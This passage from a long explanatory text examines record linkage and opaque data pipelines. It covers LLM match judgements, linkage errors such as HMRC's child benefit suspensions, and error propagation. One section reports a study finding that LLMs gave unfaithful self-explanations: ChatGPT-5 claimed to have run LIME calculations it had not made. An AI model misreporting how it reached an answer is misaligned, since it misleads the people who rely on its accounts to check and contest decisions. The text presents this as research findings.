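A pipeline can also ask an LLM whether two records belong together, which changes what the institution can check. With Fellegi–Sunter weights, a clerk can see that the surname added 9.89 points and the postcode subtracted 3.32, and can dispute either number. An LLM gives a yes or no, perhaps with a probability, and any explanation it adds may not describe how it reached the answer. Its answer may also depend on the wording of the question and whatever else the pipeline includes in the prompt.

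### Why growing clusters attract false matches

Records often arrive one at a time, and the pipeline must decide whether each belongs to an existing cluster. A natural approach is to give the LLM all the records already in the cluster and ask whether the new one fits. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, tested how the answers change as the cluster grows.

The researchers used a database of French public contracts, in which the same supplier appears under different names and addresses. Official company numbers show which records belong together, and the researchers hid these numbers from the models. They selected all 266 legal entities with at least 17 records. For each entity, they set aside one true record and found two lookalikes, records of other entities with similar names. They then asked the models whether each of these three records belonged with 1,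 2, 4, 8 or 16 verified records of the entity. The records gave only a name, city and postcode.

The table gives the percentage of lookalikes and the percentage of true records that each model accepted. Han and colleagues tested the two Claude models on a random sample of 100 of the entities.

| Model | Lookalikes accepted, 1 record shown | Lookalikes accepted, 16 shown | True records accepted, 1 shown | True records accepted, 16 shown |
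|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8 | 25.0 | 22.6 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1 | 37.6 | 22.2 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5 | 36.8 | 18.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 81.2 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 4.1 | 17.7 | 14.3 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.4 | 24.1 | 2.6 | 62.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 11 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 0 | 53 |

The false-match rate rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in the six open models, by 24.0 points in Claude Sonnet 5 and by 22.0 in Claude Haiku 5.5. Sonnet's rate still rose, from 4.5 to 25.0 per cent, when it was allowed to reason before answering.

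The models also accepted many more true records, but the extra information had mostly not made them better at the task. Han and colleagues calculated how often a model scored a true record above a lookalike, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Qwen2.5-32B, this rose only from 0.72 to 0.80. The model had become a little better at telling companies apart, but it accepted matches far more readily, as if its threshold had been lowered. When the researchers raised the threshold until false matches fell back to their original rate, the model found 10.7 per cent of the true records, fewer than the 18.0 per cent it had found with one record. Of the six open models, only Qwen3-32B clearly gained from the extra records.

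False matches increased because the records varied, not because the questions were longer. Repeating the same record 16 times lowered the false match rate for five of the six open models and raised it by about one percentage point for Mistral. Each different record adds another city, legal form or word that a lookalike might share, while the features that set the lookalike apart stay the same. Three of the models accepted lookalikes that they had rejected when comparing them with each of the 16 records separately. Mistral wrongly accepted 24.1 per cent of lookalikes when it was given all 16 records together, but matched only 7.3 per cent to at least one record when it compared them separately.

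### How one wrong merge leads to others

Han and colleagues then replaced one of the four verified records in a cluster with a lookalike, to simulate an earlier false match. They asked the models whether a second record from the lookalike's company belonged in the cluster. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 55.1 per cent of such records, up from 30.8 per cent when the cluster was clean. The rate rose in all six open models and in Claude Haiku 5.5, where it went from 7.5 to 14.2 per cent. It also rose in Claude Sonnet 5, but the increase was statistically clear only when the model reasoned before answering.

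The models were right in a sense, because the question described every record in the cluster as verified and the second record resembled one of them. But a real pipeline also treats its own earlier guesses as verified. One early mistake can therefore lead it to add the rest of another company's records to the cluster, and a regulator might conclude that one supplier won contracts that went to two.

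The growing-cluster effect did not appear in contract notices from Czechia and Bulgaria. In tests on 102 companies, showing the models 16 records instead of one changed the false match rate by between −9.3 and +2.0 points. These notices gave full addresses, and one record was usually enough to identify a company. With a single record, the models found 77 to 99 per cent of the true matches, compared with 3 to 42 per cent in the French data. Adding street addresses to the French records did not remove the effect, so the number of fields cannot be the whole explanation. A wrong merge still caused damage in the Czech and Bulgarian data. With four records shown, one false match raised Qwen2.5-32B's acceptance of related records from 2.4 to 67.5 per cent.

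The remedy that worked was a single threshold, set using records whose correct links were known. Han and colleagues tested it on 2,572 easily confused records that arrived in random order, choosing the threshold so that precision would be at least as high as when the model saw only the first record of each cluster. Five of the six open models then found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true links, with no detectable loss of precision. Setting separate thresholds for different cluster sizes or rechecking the members of each cluster brought no further improvement. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help, and neither did showing them only the last few records.

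The test was too small to rule out that the remedy lowers precision by several points for some models. An institution also needs labelled records from its own files to set the threshold. The remedy cannot remove errors in which the model gives its answer a probability close to 1. In clusters of eight or more records, Qwen2.5-32B assigned a match probability of 0.9999 or higher in 83 per cent of its errors.

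The rates in the table are also much higher than they would be for an ordinary file, because the researchers chose lookalikes and companies with many records. In the full database, 88 per cent of the suppliers with a valid company number had only one record. But the 266 entities had won almost 10 per cent of that group's contract lots, so errors among them could matter a great deal to anyone studying who wins public money.

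### Why researchers cannot see the linkage errors

Often, one group of people links the records and another uses them. In many countries, a trusted organisation receives the names, addresses and birth dates, works out which records belong to the same person and gives each person a meaningless code. Researchers receive the medical or school records with these codes instead of names. In Western Australia and Wales, for example, researchers use such codes to join data from several sources without seeing any identifiers.

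Keeping names from researchers and medical details from linkers protects privacy, but it also hides linkage mistakes from both groups. Suppose a pipeline links a man's hospital record to his sister's. A researcher may notice that the man has apparently given birth, but cannot look at the names to find out why. The linkers could check the names, but without medical details they have no reason to suspect a mistake. If the mistake is less obvious, such as giving the man his sister's asthma, the researcher has no reason to notice it either. Harron and colleagues call this the "black box" of data linkage, and it exists even when the linkage method is a simple rule that anyone could follow.

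Some institutions encrypt names before linkage. Ordinary encryption turns "John" and "Jon" into different strings, so the pipeline can no longer detect that they are similar. Newer methods split each name into pairs of letters before encoding it, which preserves some of the similarity. But the person linking the records cannot see spelling mistakes in the encoded names.

Privacy rules can make privacy harder to protect. Doidge and colleagues point out that when institutions collect fewer identifying details, they become less certain which records belong to whom. If a patient asks a hospital to keep her data out of research, the hospital may then fail to find all of it.

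Institutions can reduce the problem without giving researchers any names. England's health service has supplied a rank for each link that indicates which fields agreed, and the GUILD guidelines list other information that linkers should pass on. A researcher can then repeat an analysis with only the strongest links and see whether the result changes. An institute in Ontario does both the linking and the analysis, and restricts full access to a few staff. This makes the links easier to check (a later section covers how) but requires more trust in the institute.

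### Whose records go wrong

Doidge and colleagues report that linkage errors commonly vary with age, gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. Harron and colleagues add that vulnerable and deprived groups can have lower match rates.

A pipeline that treats every missing or changed detail as evidence against a match will miss more matches among people whose details change or whose names do not fit the form. Women who change their surname when they marry no longer match on surname, one of the most heavily weighted fields. People who move frequently are less likely to match on postcode. In Brazil, a woman with five names may have all of them in one database and only the first and last in another.

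A single accuracy figure can hide the fact that a pipeline misses more matches in some groups than in others. Suppose a pipeline finds 95 per cent of all true matches, but only 80 per cent among people who have recently moved house. If those people are sicker than average, a study of the linked records will make the population look healthier than it is. The researchers may not be able to detect the error, since the information about who moved is often in a file they never receive.

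The effect of linkage errors on published research is less certain. *The Impact of Data Linkage Errors on Health and Social Research* (Monchka, Bodawatte Gedara and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies that had measured it, and 11 of them reported a considerable impact on the results. False matches made effects look smaller than they were, because they mixed one person's outcomes with another's circumstances. Missed matches made estimates less precise and disproportionately excluded some groups. The review is better evidence that linkage errors can change a finding than of how often they do, because 13 studies are few for such a common technique, and researchers may be more likely to study linkage errors, or to publish the results, where they expect a problem.

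### The suspended child benefit payments

In 2025, linked records led the British tax authority, HMRC, to stop child benefit payments to thousands of families who were entitled to them. About 6.9 million families receive the benefit, and they generally have to live in the UK. HMRC often did not know when someone had moved abroad, so it asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to check claimants against airline passenger records and identify anyone who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

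There is no good evidence that machine learning was involved. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes data matching followed by staff decisions, and HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making to suspend payments. The audit does not explain how the Home Office matched passengers to claimants, so it is unclear whether that step used a trained model. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025) calls the scheme an AI system, but only because it flagged people automatically, and this is an AI-generated entry in an incident database, not the OECD's official view. The case is still useful because the same thing could easily happen with a trained model.

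HMRC had tried the method in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked payroll records for signs that the person was still working in the UK, which removed about 12 per cent of the matches. Of the 3,656 claimants whose payments HMRC then suspended, 61 per cent turned out to be ineligible.

For the wider rollout in August 2025, HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned to use. It considered the payroll check too complicated for their temporary replacements and moved it to the end of the process. Staff decided this at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment, and no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. The travel data also covered five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only afterwards. The Home Office returned 40,537 matches. By October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries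 and suspended the payments in each case before asking for evidence.

The pipeline often identified the right person but treated a missing return record as evidence that the person was abroad, so most of the resulting errors were not false matches in the usual sense. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so someone who cancelled a trip could appear to have left and never returned. The rollout used only flight data, so people who flew out and came home by ferry or train also appeared to be abroad. Families in Northern Ireland often flew home to Dublin and drove across the border, which left no record of their return.

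Some cases do look like false matches. The auditors mention travel records attributed to the wrong person. *'Deeply troubling'*, The Detail's news report on the suspensions, describes a single parent in East Yorkshire who learned that she had supposedly moved to Spain, though she had never been there and had no passport. She feared that someone had stolen her identity, but a mistaken link to another person's journey would also explain it.

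The latest figures come from Marks (2026), a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the families as eligible and 9,300, or 39 per cent, as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants (90 per cent) were eligible.

Earlier reports made the matching look much worse. The Detail reported that HMRC had found only 4.3 per cent of the claimants ineligible by the end of November 2025. But almost a third of the cases were still open, and ineligible claims generally took longer to confirm.

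A link that is right 39 per cent of the time can justify further inquiry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would send a case this doubtful to a person, and HMRC could have done the equivalent by checking its own payroll records. When HMRC brought back a simplified version of that check in October, it cleared 5,327 of the suspended claimants, or 22 per cent. Those families had lost their payments even though HMRC already held evidence that they were working in the UK.

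HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, with the payroll check first and ferry and rail records added to the flight records. It now gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends anything. By late July, it had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of those claimants ineligible.

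## Why professionals cannot see how an output was produced

A parent who lost her child benefit payments had no way to see how the Home Office had matched airline passengers to claimants, though the method may have been a simple rule that anybody could understand. An official could decide to reveal the method, but MEDLINE's neural network would be hard to follow even if it were public. The National Library of Medicine could publish every number in it, and a doctor whose search missed an article would still not learn why the article lacked a heading.

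### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or governments. The second is that most people lack the technical training to understand the system. The third is the nature of machine-learning models and the scale at which they work.

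Secrecy, lack of training and the complexity of the model can all prevent professionals from seeing how record-linkage software produced an output. A company that sells the software may keep its weights secret so that competitors cannot copy them. If it published them, a records clerk might not understand them, but she could learn to by taking a course. If the company then replaced the weights with an LLM, neither publication nor a course would be enough. An LLM performs billions of multiplications to decide whether two records match, and no single one of them represents the surname.

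Much of the philosophical work on opacity starts from a definition by Paul Humphreys, which Durán and Formanek (2018) quote and develop in *Grounds for trust*. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all because of human limits. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a philosophy essay, points out that Burrell never defines opacity and that the kind she attributes to machine learning is a variant of Humphreys's notion.

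Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person and a time. A pipeline can be opaque to a clerk but clear to the engineer who built it, and it can become opaque to her once she has forgotten the details. Durán and Formanek add that a person may not know the steps either because she has no access to them or because she has access but cannot check them all. Their example is a program that only prints "hello world". Someone who understands the computer's circuits can justify everything that happens when it runs. With a much longer program, the same person would run out of time, even if every step were just as simple.

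Professionals cannot see a linkage rule that is kept secret. They can see a published neural network, but they still cannot check how it produced an output. An institution that publishes more information therefore solves only the problem of access.

Taken literally, though, the definition is too strict for professional work. A cataloguer needs to know the steps that somebody might reasonably dispute, such as the decision not to give a book on brewing a heading for taxation. She does not need to know every step the database takes to fetch a heading she looks up.

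### What a pipeline adds

Even when the model is simple, a pipeline can hide how it produced an output, partly because different teams run different steps. The essay on the division of labour connects this with opacity and suggests that the idea may be much older than modern computing. At a statistical agency, one team might extract the text of an injury report, another might train the classifier, and an outside company might have supplied the starting model. Nobody could then explain more than their own part of the process. Some data linkage projects divide the work this way deliberately, to keep names from the analysts and medical details from the linkers.

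Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, regards such teamwork as a strength because one member may notice what another overlooks. That is true while people are building a system together, but teamwork is less helpful to a coder who has to ask two teams and a supplier why a report got a particular code two years earlier.

Data preparation steps often go unrecorded. Durán observes that programmers do not document every line of code, and that full documentation would still not guarantee understanding. Suppose a cleaning script deletes everything after a slash, so that "firefighter/paramedic" reaches the classifier as "firefighter". The classifier then assigns the occupation code for firefighters with a high confidence score. A coder who compares the original form with the assigned code will probably blame the model, even though the model never received the word "paramedic".

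A supplier may also change the model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. In one example, a doctor enters a patient's details and receives a diagnosis. After an update, she enters the details of an identical patient and receives a different diagnosis. Two hospitals can also receive different diagnoses for identical patients at the same time if they update their copies of a system separately on local data.

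A doctor can't assume that an updated model's answer is better than the earlier version's. Hatherley cites research showing that adding training data sometimes lowers overall accuracy, and that training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. People also learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. In one study he cites, the accuracy of people working with a model dropped sharply after an update and recovered only once they were used to the new version.

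A library that sends titles to a company's LLM is more exposed to the effects of model updates than the doctor Hatherley describes, because the company may not announce them. If it doesn't, the librarian would see only that books on walkouts had stopped getting the heading for strikes.

The word "pipeline" also hides human choices. Bennett and colleagues prefer the image of a network, which they take from a study of how biologists turn DNA into data. A pipeline implies movement in one direction, but people who prepare data return to earlier steps, argue about cases and change the categories. Companies often outsource the labelling of training examples, and the labellers' doubts rarely reach the people who design the model.

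Harper and Randall (2024) argue in *Machine Learning and the Work of the User* that no machine-learning system learns without human intervention. Engineers decide which features of the data to store. Even when a system looks for patterns in unlabelled data, people sort its results and decide which patterns matter.

These choices can be the real reason for an output. Suppose the labellers were told to code anyone with two jobs by the first one listed. A classifier trained on their labels would code a firefighter/paramedic as a firefighter. The best explanation would be that instruction, which may survive only in an old email. Studying the model would show that it tends to favour the first job in the title, but not that a person chose this rule.

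The table sets out who could remove each source of opacity and what it would cost.

| Source of opacity | Who could remove it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The supplier or agency that keeps the secret | Competitors can copy the method and fraudsters can evade it |
| Lack of training | The employer | Staff time and course fees |
| Complexity | Nobody completely, though the institution could choose a simpler model | Often accuracy, as with MEDLINE's older rule-based program |
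| Work split between teams | The institution, by giving someone access to every step | Staff time and sometimes privacy |
| Unrecorded preparation | The people who write the scripts | Slower work |
| Silent updates | The supplier, by announcing changes and keeping old versions | Running several versions at once |
| Hidden human choices | Whoever instructs the labellers | Keeping notes from the start, since later reconstruction may be impossible |

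Complexity is the only cause of opacity that no one can remove. But the philosopher Julian Newman, whose view Durán and Formanek discuss, treats opacity in computer simulations as a symptom of bad software engineering. He argues that software built from clear, separate modules would not be opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering hides things too, because modules are designed so that other programmers can use them without knowing what is inside.

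Newman seems right about unrecorded scripts and silent updates in pipelines, which better practice would largely prevent. He is wrong about trained networks. Training set the weights of MEDLINE's network, so no programmer could have written them more clearly.

### How bankers came to trust tools they did not understand

Opacity caused by a lack of training may be hard to cure, because people may not take the chance to understand a tool even when they have it. For *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (2021), Anthony spent two years observing four groups in an investment bank, where bankers used software to process financial data and then had to decide whether to trust the resulting analysis. Her earlier dissertation, *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (2018), explains that this was worth studying because tools for knowledge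 workers increasingly have assumptions built into them that the workers would once have made themselves.

The groups checked their analyses in one of two ways. In some groups, the junior bankers gathered the data and ran the software, and only the senior bankers interpreted the results, which Anthony calls partitioning. In the others, the junior bankers also interpreted the results, and the senior bankers gave them feedback on their reasoning and choices, which she calls co-construction.

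All the groups checked their work, but only the co-construction groups were aware of the algorithms in their tools and understood how these could affect an analysis. In the partitioning groups, junior and senior bankers alike took the algorithms for granted. This influenced the analyses they produced. It also limited how much expertise the junior bankers developed, which affected their careers. (A later section deals with the loss of skill.)

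In a hypothetical example, a program values a small local airline by comparing it with similar companies, and by default it treats companies in the same industry as similar. A junior banker accepts the default because his job is to produce the number. The senior banker finds the number plausible but has never seen the setting. Each does his own part reasonably well, but neither asks whether the airline should be compared with a global one. If the junior banker had to defend the number, somebody would probably ask which companies were used in the comparison.

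Anthony studied only four groups in one bank and did not assign their ways of working, so the co-construction groups may have had more curious bankers or more time. Still, her study is good evidence that an organisation can do a lot of checking and still understand little about the outputs it checks.

Co-construction is less certain to work with a neural network. The bankers in those groups could evidently learn enough about their algorithms to see how they mattered. A junior coder defending a code assigned by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' transformer could reread the injury report and argue that the code was right, but she could not say how the model had arrived at it.

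Banks have since adopted LLMs as well. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a Morgan Stanley assistant that answers financial advisers' questions from the bank's own research and links each answer to its source documents. An adviser can check that the linked document supports the answer, but cannot tell from the link why the assistant retrieved that document or whether it missed a better one.

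Bankers do not seem to trust such tools blindly. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports a survey of 129 current and former investment bankers, only 10 per cent of whom thought current AI tools met their needs. The most common complaints were too many errors (78 per cent) and the need for significant manual review (66 per cent). But the survey collected opinions, whereas Anthony watched people work. The partitioning groups she studied also reviewed their analyses, so a banker who reports a lot of manual review may still know little about how the tool works.

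### Explaining a single decision

If nobody can follow the whole model, it might be enough to explain one answer at a time. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested this for record linkage. They illustrate the main ideas with two camera records:

- Model: Nikon D850. Sensor: Full-frame CMOS.
- Model: Nikon D750. Sensor: CMOS.

A language model compares a record for a "D850" with one for a "D750" and correctly decides that they describe different cameras. One way to explain the decision is feature attribution, which scores each word or field by how much it contributed. Here "D850" might get 0.8, "D750" 0.6 and "Full-frame" 0.1. Another is a counterfactual, a small change to the records that would reverse the answer. For example, changing "D850" to "D750" might change the answer to a match.

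Both explanations sound plausible, but they may not be faithful, meaning that they may not reflect what the model actually used. Suppose the model rejected the match because only one record contained "Full-frame", and would have done so whatever the model numbers were. A clerk would still find an explanation that gave "D850" the highest score plausible, because a clerk would have looked at the model numbers. A faithful explanation would give the model's actual reason, even if it was a bad one, and the institution could learn from it, for example, that it should standardise the sensor descriptions.

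Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful without looking inside the model. They remove the words or fields with the highest scores and run the model again. If those features mattered, its performance should fall sharply. Teofili and colleagues removed between 10 and 90 per cent of the features in steps, plotted the F1 score at each step and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means a more faithful explanation. Counterfactuals are simpler to test. The researchers made the suggested change, ran the model again and calculated the share of answers that flipped, which they call validity.

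### How far the models' own explanations hold up

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the LLM for one along with its answer. Teofili and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They used ten datasets on subjects including cameras, watches, beers and restaurants. Three of the ten were synthetic, so the models could not have seen them in training. They worded the request in three ways: a plain instruction, an instruction with ten worked examples, and an instruction to reason step by step.

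The models were mostly good at matching. ChatGPT-5's F1 scores ranged from 0.79 on fictional car parts to a perfect 1 on restaurants. But the models' explanations changed with the wording of the request. The researchers compared how the models ranked the fields by importance, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For Claude and Llama, the agreement between two wordings was often between 0 and 0.5. For ChatGPT-5, it averaged about 0.6. Importance scores for whole fields were often almost unrelated to those for the words in the fields.

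A different prompt might really change how a model decides, so instability alone does not prove that the explanations were false. The faithfulness tests are stronger evidence. The table compares the models' own explanations with those from perturbation methods, which change the input and observe the effect on the answer. The perturbation column also includes a hybrid version of these methods that requires less computation.

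| Test | Models' own explanations | Perturbation and hybrid methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, single words (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Validity of counterfactuals, whole fields (higher is better) | 0.63 to 0.81 | 0.82 to 1 |

Changes to a field that a model predicted would reverse its own answer failed to do so roughly 20 to 35 per cent of the time. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped ChatGPT-5 and Llama with whole fields but made little difference with single words. They did little for Claude with either.

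Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores, and collected 20 replies from each. Claude described a rough comparison of the fields and said it had not run a formal method. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, a well-known perturbation method, and supplied the formula, but in several replies it called its numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama gave a different method from one record to the next. The researchers concluded that none of the models had run a formal method.

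With the plain and step-by-step prompts, Claude's explanations were also much less faithful when its answer was wrong, which is when an institution most needs to know what happened. Worked examples removed most of this difference, and there was hardly any difference for the other two models.

The exact figures will not apply to every pipeline, because these models are no longer the newest and matching products is easier to study than matching people. The warning about fluent explanations probably still applies, since even ChatGPT-5, the best of the three at feature attribution, described calculations it had not made.

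### What better explanations cost

A perturbation method tests how a model's output changes when its input changes, without looking inside the model. LEMON, one such method, makes many versions of the two Nikon records with different words hidden or replaced and runs the model on each version. It then fits a simple formula to the outputs, with one weight for each word. If the output changes whenever "D850" disappears but rarely changes when "Full-frame" does, "D850" gets the larger weight.

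Another method, CERTA, uses an additional record that gets the opposite answer. For the D850, it would look for a camera record that the model does match to the D750, and copy its fields into the D850's record until the answer flips. By repeating this with many records, CERTA estimates how often changing each field is necessary to flip the answer and which sets of changes are sufficient.

CERTA's counterfactuals flipped the answer every time, for every model and dataset. This is unsurprising, because the method searches for changes that flip the answer and tests them as it goes. The faithfulness test also resembles perturbation methods, since it removes parts of the input. The comparison is still fair for a clerk who wants to know what would have changed the answer, because a method that tries out changes is more trustworthy than a model's guess.

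The drawback is that each version of the records requires another query to the LLM. If a pipeline compares 10,000 pairs a day and the method needs 200 versions of each, explaining the day's comparisons would take two million queries, compared with 10,000 to make them.

Teofili and colleagues therefore built a hybrid called ELLMER. It uses all three prompts to get the LLM's own explanations, keeps the words or fields that come up most often, and experiments only on those. Its results were nearly as good as the full methods'. The researchers report a saving of up to a factor of ten in their abstract, and a factor of between ten and a hundred in their results.

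An institution could save far more queries by explaining only disputed decisions. In the example above, if five people complain in a day, even the query-intensive method needs only 1,000 queries. The number of queries is therefore a weak reason to refuse an explanation to someone who asks, though it is a strong reason not to explain every decision.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation covers only the model's step in the pipeline. If the earlier blocking step had kept the two Nikon records apart, the model would never have compared them and there would be no answer to explain. The explanation also does not justify the answer. A counterfactual shows only which change would have produced another answer, and someone still has to judge whether that change should matter. A cataloguer who cites the 20 per cent rule, by contrast, gives a reason that a reader can dispute.

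### Does a good track record make insight unnecessary?

People cannot see how human judgements are produced either. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* that people can know much about their own minds only by interpreting themselves using background knowledge, much as they interpret others. *Beliefs in an Opaque Brain* argues that his assumptions lead to an even gloomier conclusion, because the evidence available to a person would massively underdetermine her beliefs about her own beliefs.

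If Carruthers is right, an injury coder who says she chose "fall" because of the wet floor may have picked the code by habit and found the reason afterwards. Her explanation would then resemble ChatGPT-5's claim to have run LIME. On this view, it would seem unfair to demand an account of a pipeline's internal process when no coder can give one of her own.

But the coder's reason is useful even if it is a poor report of what happened in her brain. The wet floor is in the injury report, so a colleague can check it. By giving the reason, she also commits to treating similar reports the same way, and others can hold her to that. An LLM can offer the same kind of reason by quoting the words "slipped on wet floor", and a supervisor can use them to defend the code. But the supervisor cannot assume that the model relied on those words, or will rely on them next time. For that, she needs either a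 faithful explanation or a record of how the model behaves.

Durán thinks an algorithm's record can be enough to justify believing its output. His theory, computational reliabilism, is one of several views on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. He and Formanek developed it for computer simulations, and he has since extended it to machine learning. On this theory, a researcher may believe an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it produces true outputs most of the time. She does not need to follow its steps, just as a biologist can trust a microscope without tracing the light through the lenses.

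Durán does not mean that a good test score is enough. He wants evidence that the algorithm would do well over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet, and he lists three sources of such evidence:

- **Technical performance:** how the developers collected the data, tested the system and dealt with errors.
- **Fit with existing knowledge:** whether the categories and assumptions make sense to experts in the field.
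- **Scrutiny by others:** whether other people have replicated, debated and accepted the results.

His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs. The network scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs.

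Durán argues that seeing inside this network would not have justified its output. It would have shown which facial features produced the label "criminal", but not that such features reveal crime. Crime depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the system represented them. He acknowledges in a note that a defender of explanations could reply that an explanation might show that the network used nothing relevant to crime. That seems right, and it suggests that explanations and track records are better used together than treated as alternatives.

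### Where the track record runs out

A track record supports trust only in cases like those tested. Durán accepts that some algorithms are only locally reliable, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments. Watson had success in the United States, although some of the claims made for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

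In data work, for example, conventional occupation coders do far worse on records from an unfamiliar source, and the German National Library's check of its categories gives librarians much less information about works that exist only online.

Hatherley raises a harder problem, which is that a system has no single reliability. A doctor can compare herself with a diagnostic model across the whole population, in her own town, or among patients with a particular disease. She may do better in one comparison and worse in another, with no obvious reason to prefer any of them. This matters most when she and the model disagree, because under reliabilism she should defer to whichever is more reliable, and that depends on the comparison she uses. She also can't question the model about its reasoning the way she could question a colleague.

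Accuracy can vary greatly between occupations. The retrieval-based occupation coder was right about almost all primary school teachers but hardly any bookkeepers. For a bookkeeper, the accuracy for bookkeepers is clearly more relevant than the overall average. But bookkeepers in small firms may differ from those in large ones, and each narrower group has fewer tested cases, until the group contains only the person in question. Updates add to the problem because the existing tests were run on the old version.

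Durán could fairly answer that human experts face the same limits. A coder with a good record on factory injuries may be poor at coding hospital ones, and nobody concludes that her record is worthless. Institutions can also test a system separately on important groups and repeat the tests after an update. This answer is often good enough for a statistician counting falls, who needs accurate totals but not the reason behind any one code.

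An algorithm's general reliability is not a good enough answer for someone who disputes her own record. Durán asks when researchers may believe an algorithm's output, but a person affected by that output has a different question. The single parent in East Yorkshire wanted to know why HMRC thought she had moved to Spain. Even if the matching had been right 99 per cent of the time, she would have learned from that figure only that mistakes were rare. Her lack of a passport was already strong evidence that HMRC had made one in her case.

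To contest the decision, she needed to see the travel record that officials had attributed to her and to know which details matched her own. Officials could provide this without understanding a neural network. If the two records shared a name and a date of birth, those matches would explain the mistake. If they shared almost nothing and a model had linked them anyway, a perturbation method could show which detail was decisive, but probably not why the model gave it so much weight.

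## How individual errors become wrong totals and conclusions

A statistician who counts falls needs the total to be right, and high accuracy does not guarantee that. The hypothetical classifier used to find falls in 1,000 injury reports was 94 per cent accurate, but it missed 40 of the 120 falls and wrongly added 20, giving a total of 100. If it had wrongly added 20 more, its accuracy would have dropped to 92 per cent, but its total would have been right.

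### Errors across several stages

If each step in a ten-step pipeline handles 95 per cent of records correctly, and errors at different steps are independent, about 60 per cent of records (0.95¹⁰) get through without an error. Lin and Yeh (2026) give this figure in *meta-pipe* when discussing their own system, which uses LLMs to carry out a systematic review in ten stages.

They think it substantially overstates the problem, for three reasons. People can correct errors at the five points where they make decisions. The statistical stages run on ordinary software, which does not make an LLM's mistakes. Many errors do not compound, because a study that the system wrongly rejects is absent from later stages.

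The first reason is plausible, but Lin and Yeh have no test results yet and say that human oversight might improve or worsen the system's accuracy. The third reason is weaker than it seems because if the system tends to reject small studies that found no effect, for example, leaving them out will make a treatment look better than it is.

The 60 per cent figure also depends on the errors being independent. If the same records fail at every step, perhaps because they are badly scanned forms, 95 per cent of records still come out correct, but if each step fails on a different 5 per cent, only half do. When errors are correlated, more records are therefore fully correct, but the errors are concentrated in the rest. If the bad scans come mostly from small employers, most of the errors will be in records of injuries at those firms. Errors can also spread between records, as when one wrong merge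 makes others more likely.

Later stages of a pipeline cannot recover items that an early filter wrongly removes. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested a pipeline on artificial product names. The best classifier had an average F1 of 0.997, but the filtering rules before it let through only 75 to 86 per cent of the products that belonged in a category, so the recall of the whole pipeline could not be higher than that.

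*MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of running stages together in another LLM system for systematic reviews. Given the right inputs, the system extracted complete results with an F1 of 86 per cent. In a separate test that ran the later stages from end to end on seven cases, the F1 was 77 per cent, still almost 10 points higher than the best rival's.

Xie and colleagues also traced errors through the saved outputs of three systems. A typical error was mistaking one result for another. For example, a system might copy a trial's six-month result when the review needs the 12-month one. A quick check against the source would not catch this, because the number does appear in the trial report. They found that such mix-ups changed the figures in the statistical analysis and then reached the final report.

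### How a rare category becomes three times too large

Even a single step can produce a badly wrong total. Suppose an agency wants to know what share of 100,000 injury reports describe an electric shock. Two numbers describe its classifier:

- Se is the share of true cases that it finds (its recall). Here it is 95 per cent.
- Sp is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. Here it is also 95 per cent.

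If the true share, p, is 2 per cent, there are 2,000 shocks and the classifier finds 1,900 of them. It also wrongly includes 5 per cent of the other 98,000 reports, which is 4,900. The agency therefore reports 6,800 shocks, or 6.8 per cent, more than three times the true share. In general:

observed share = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

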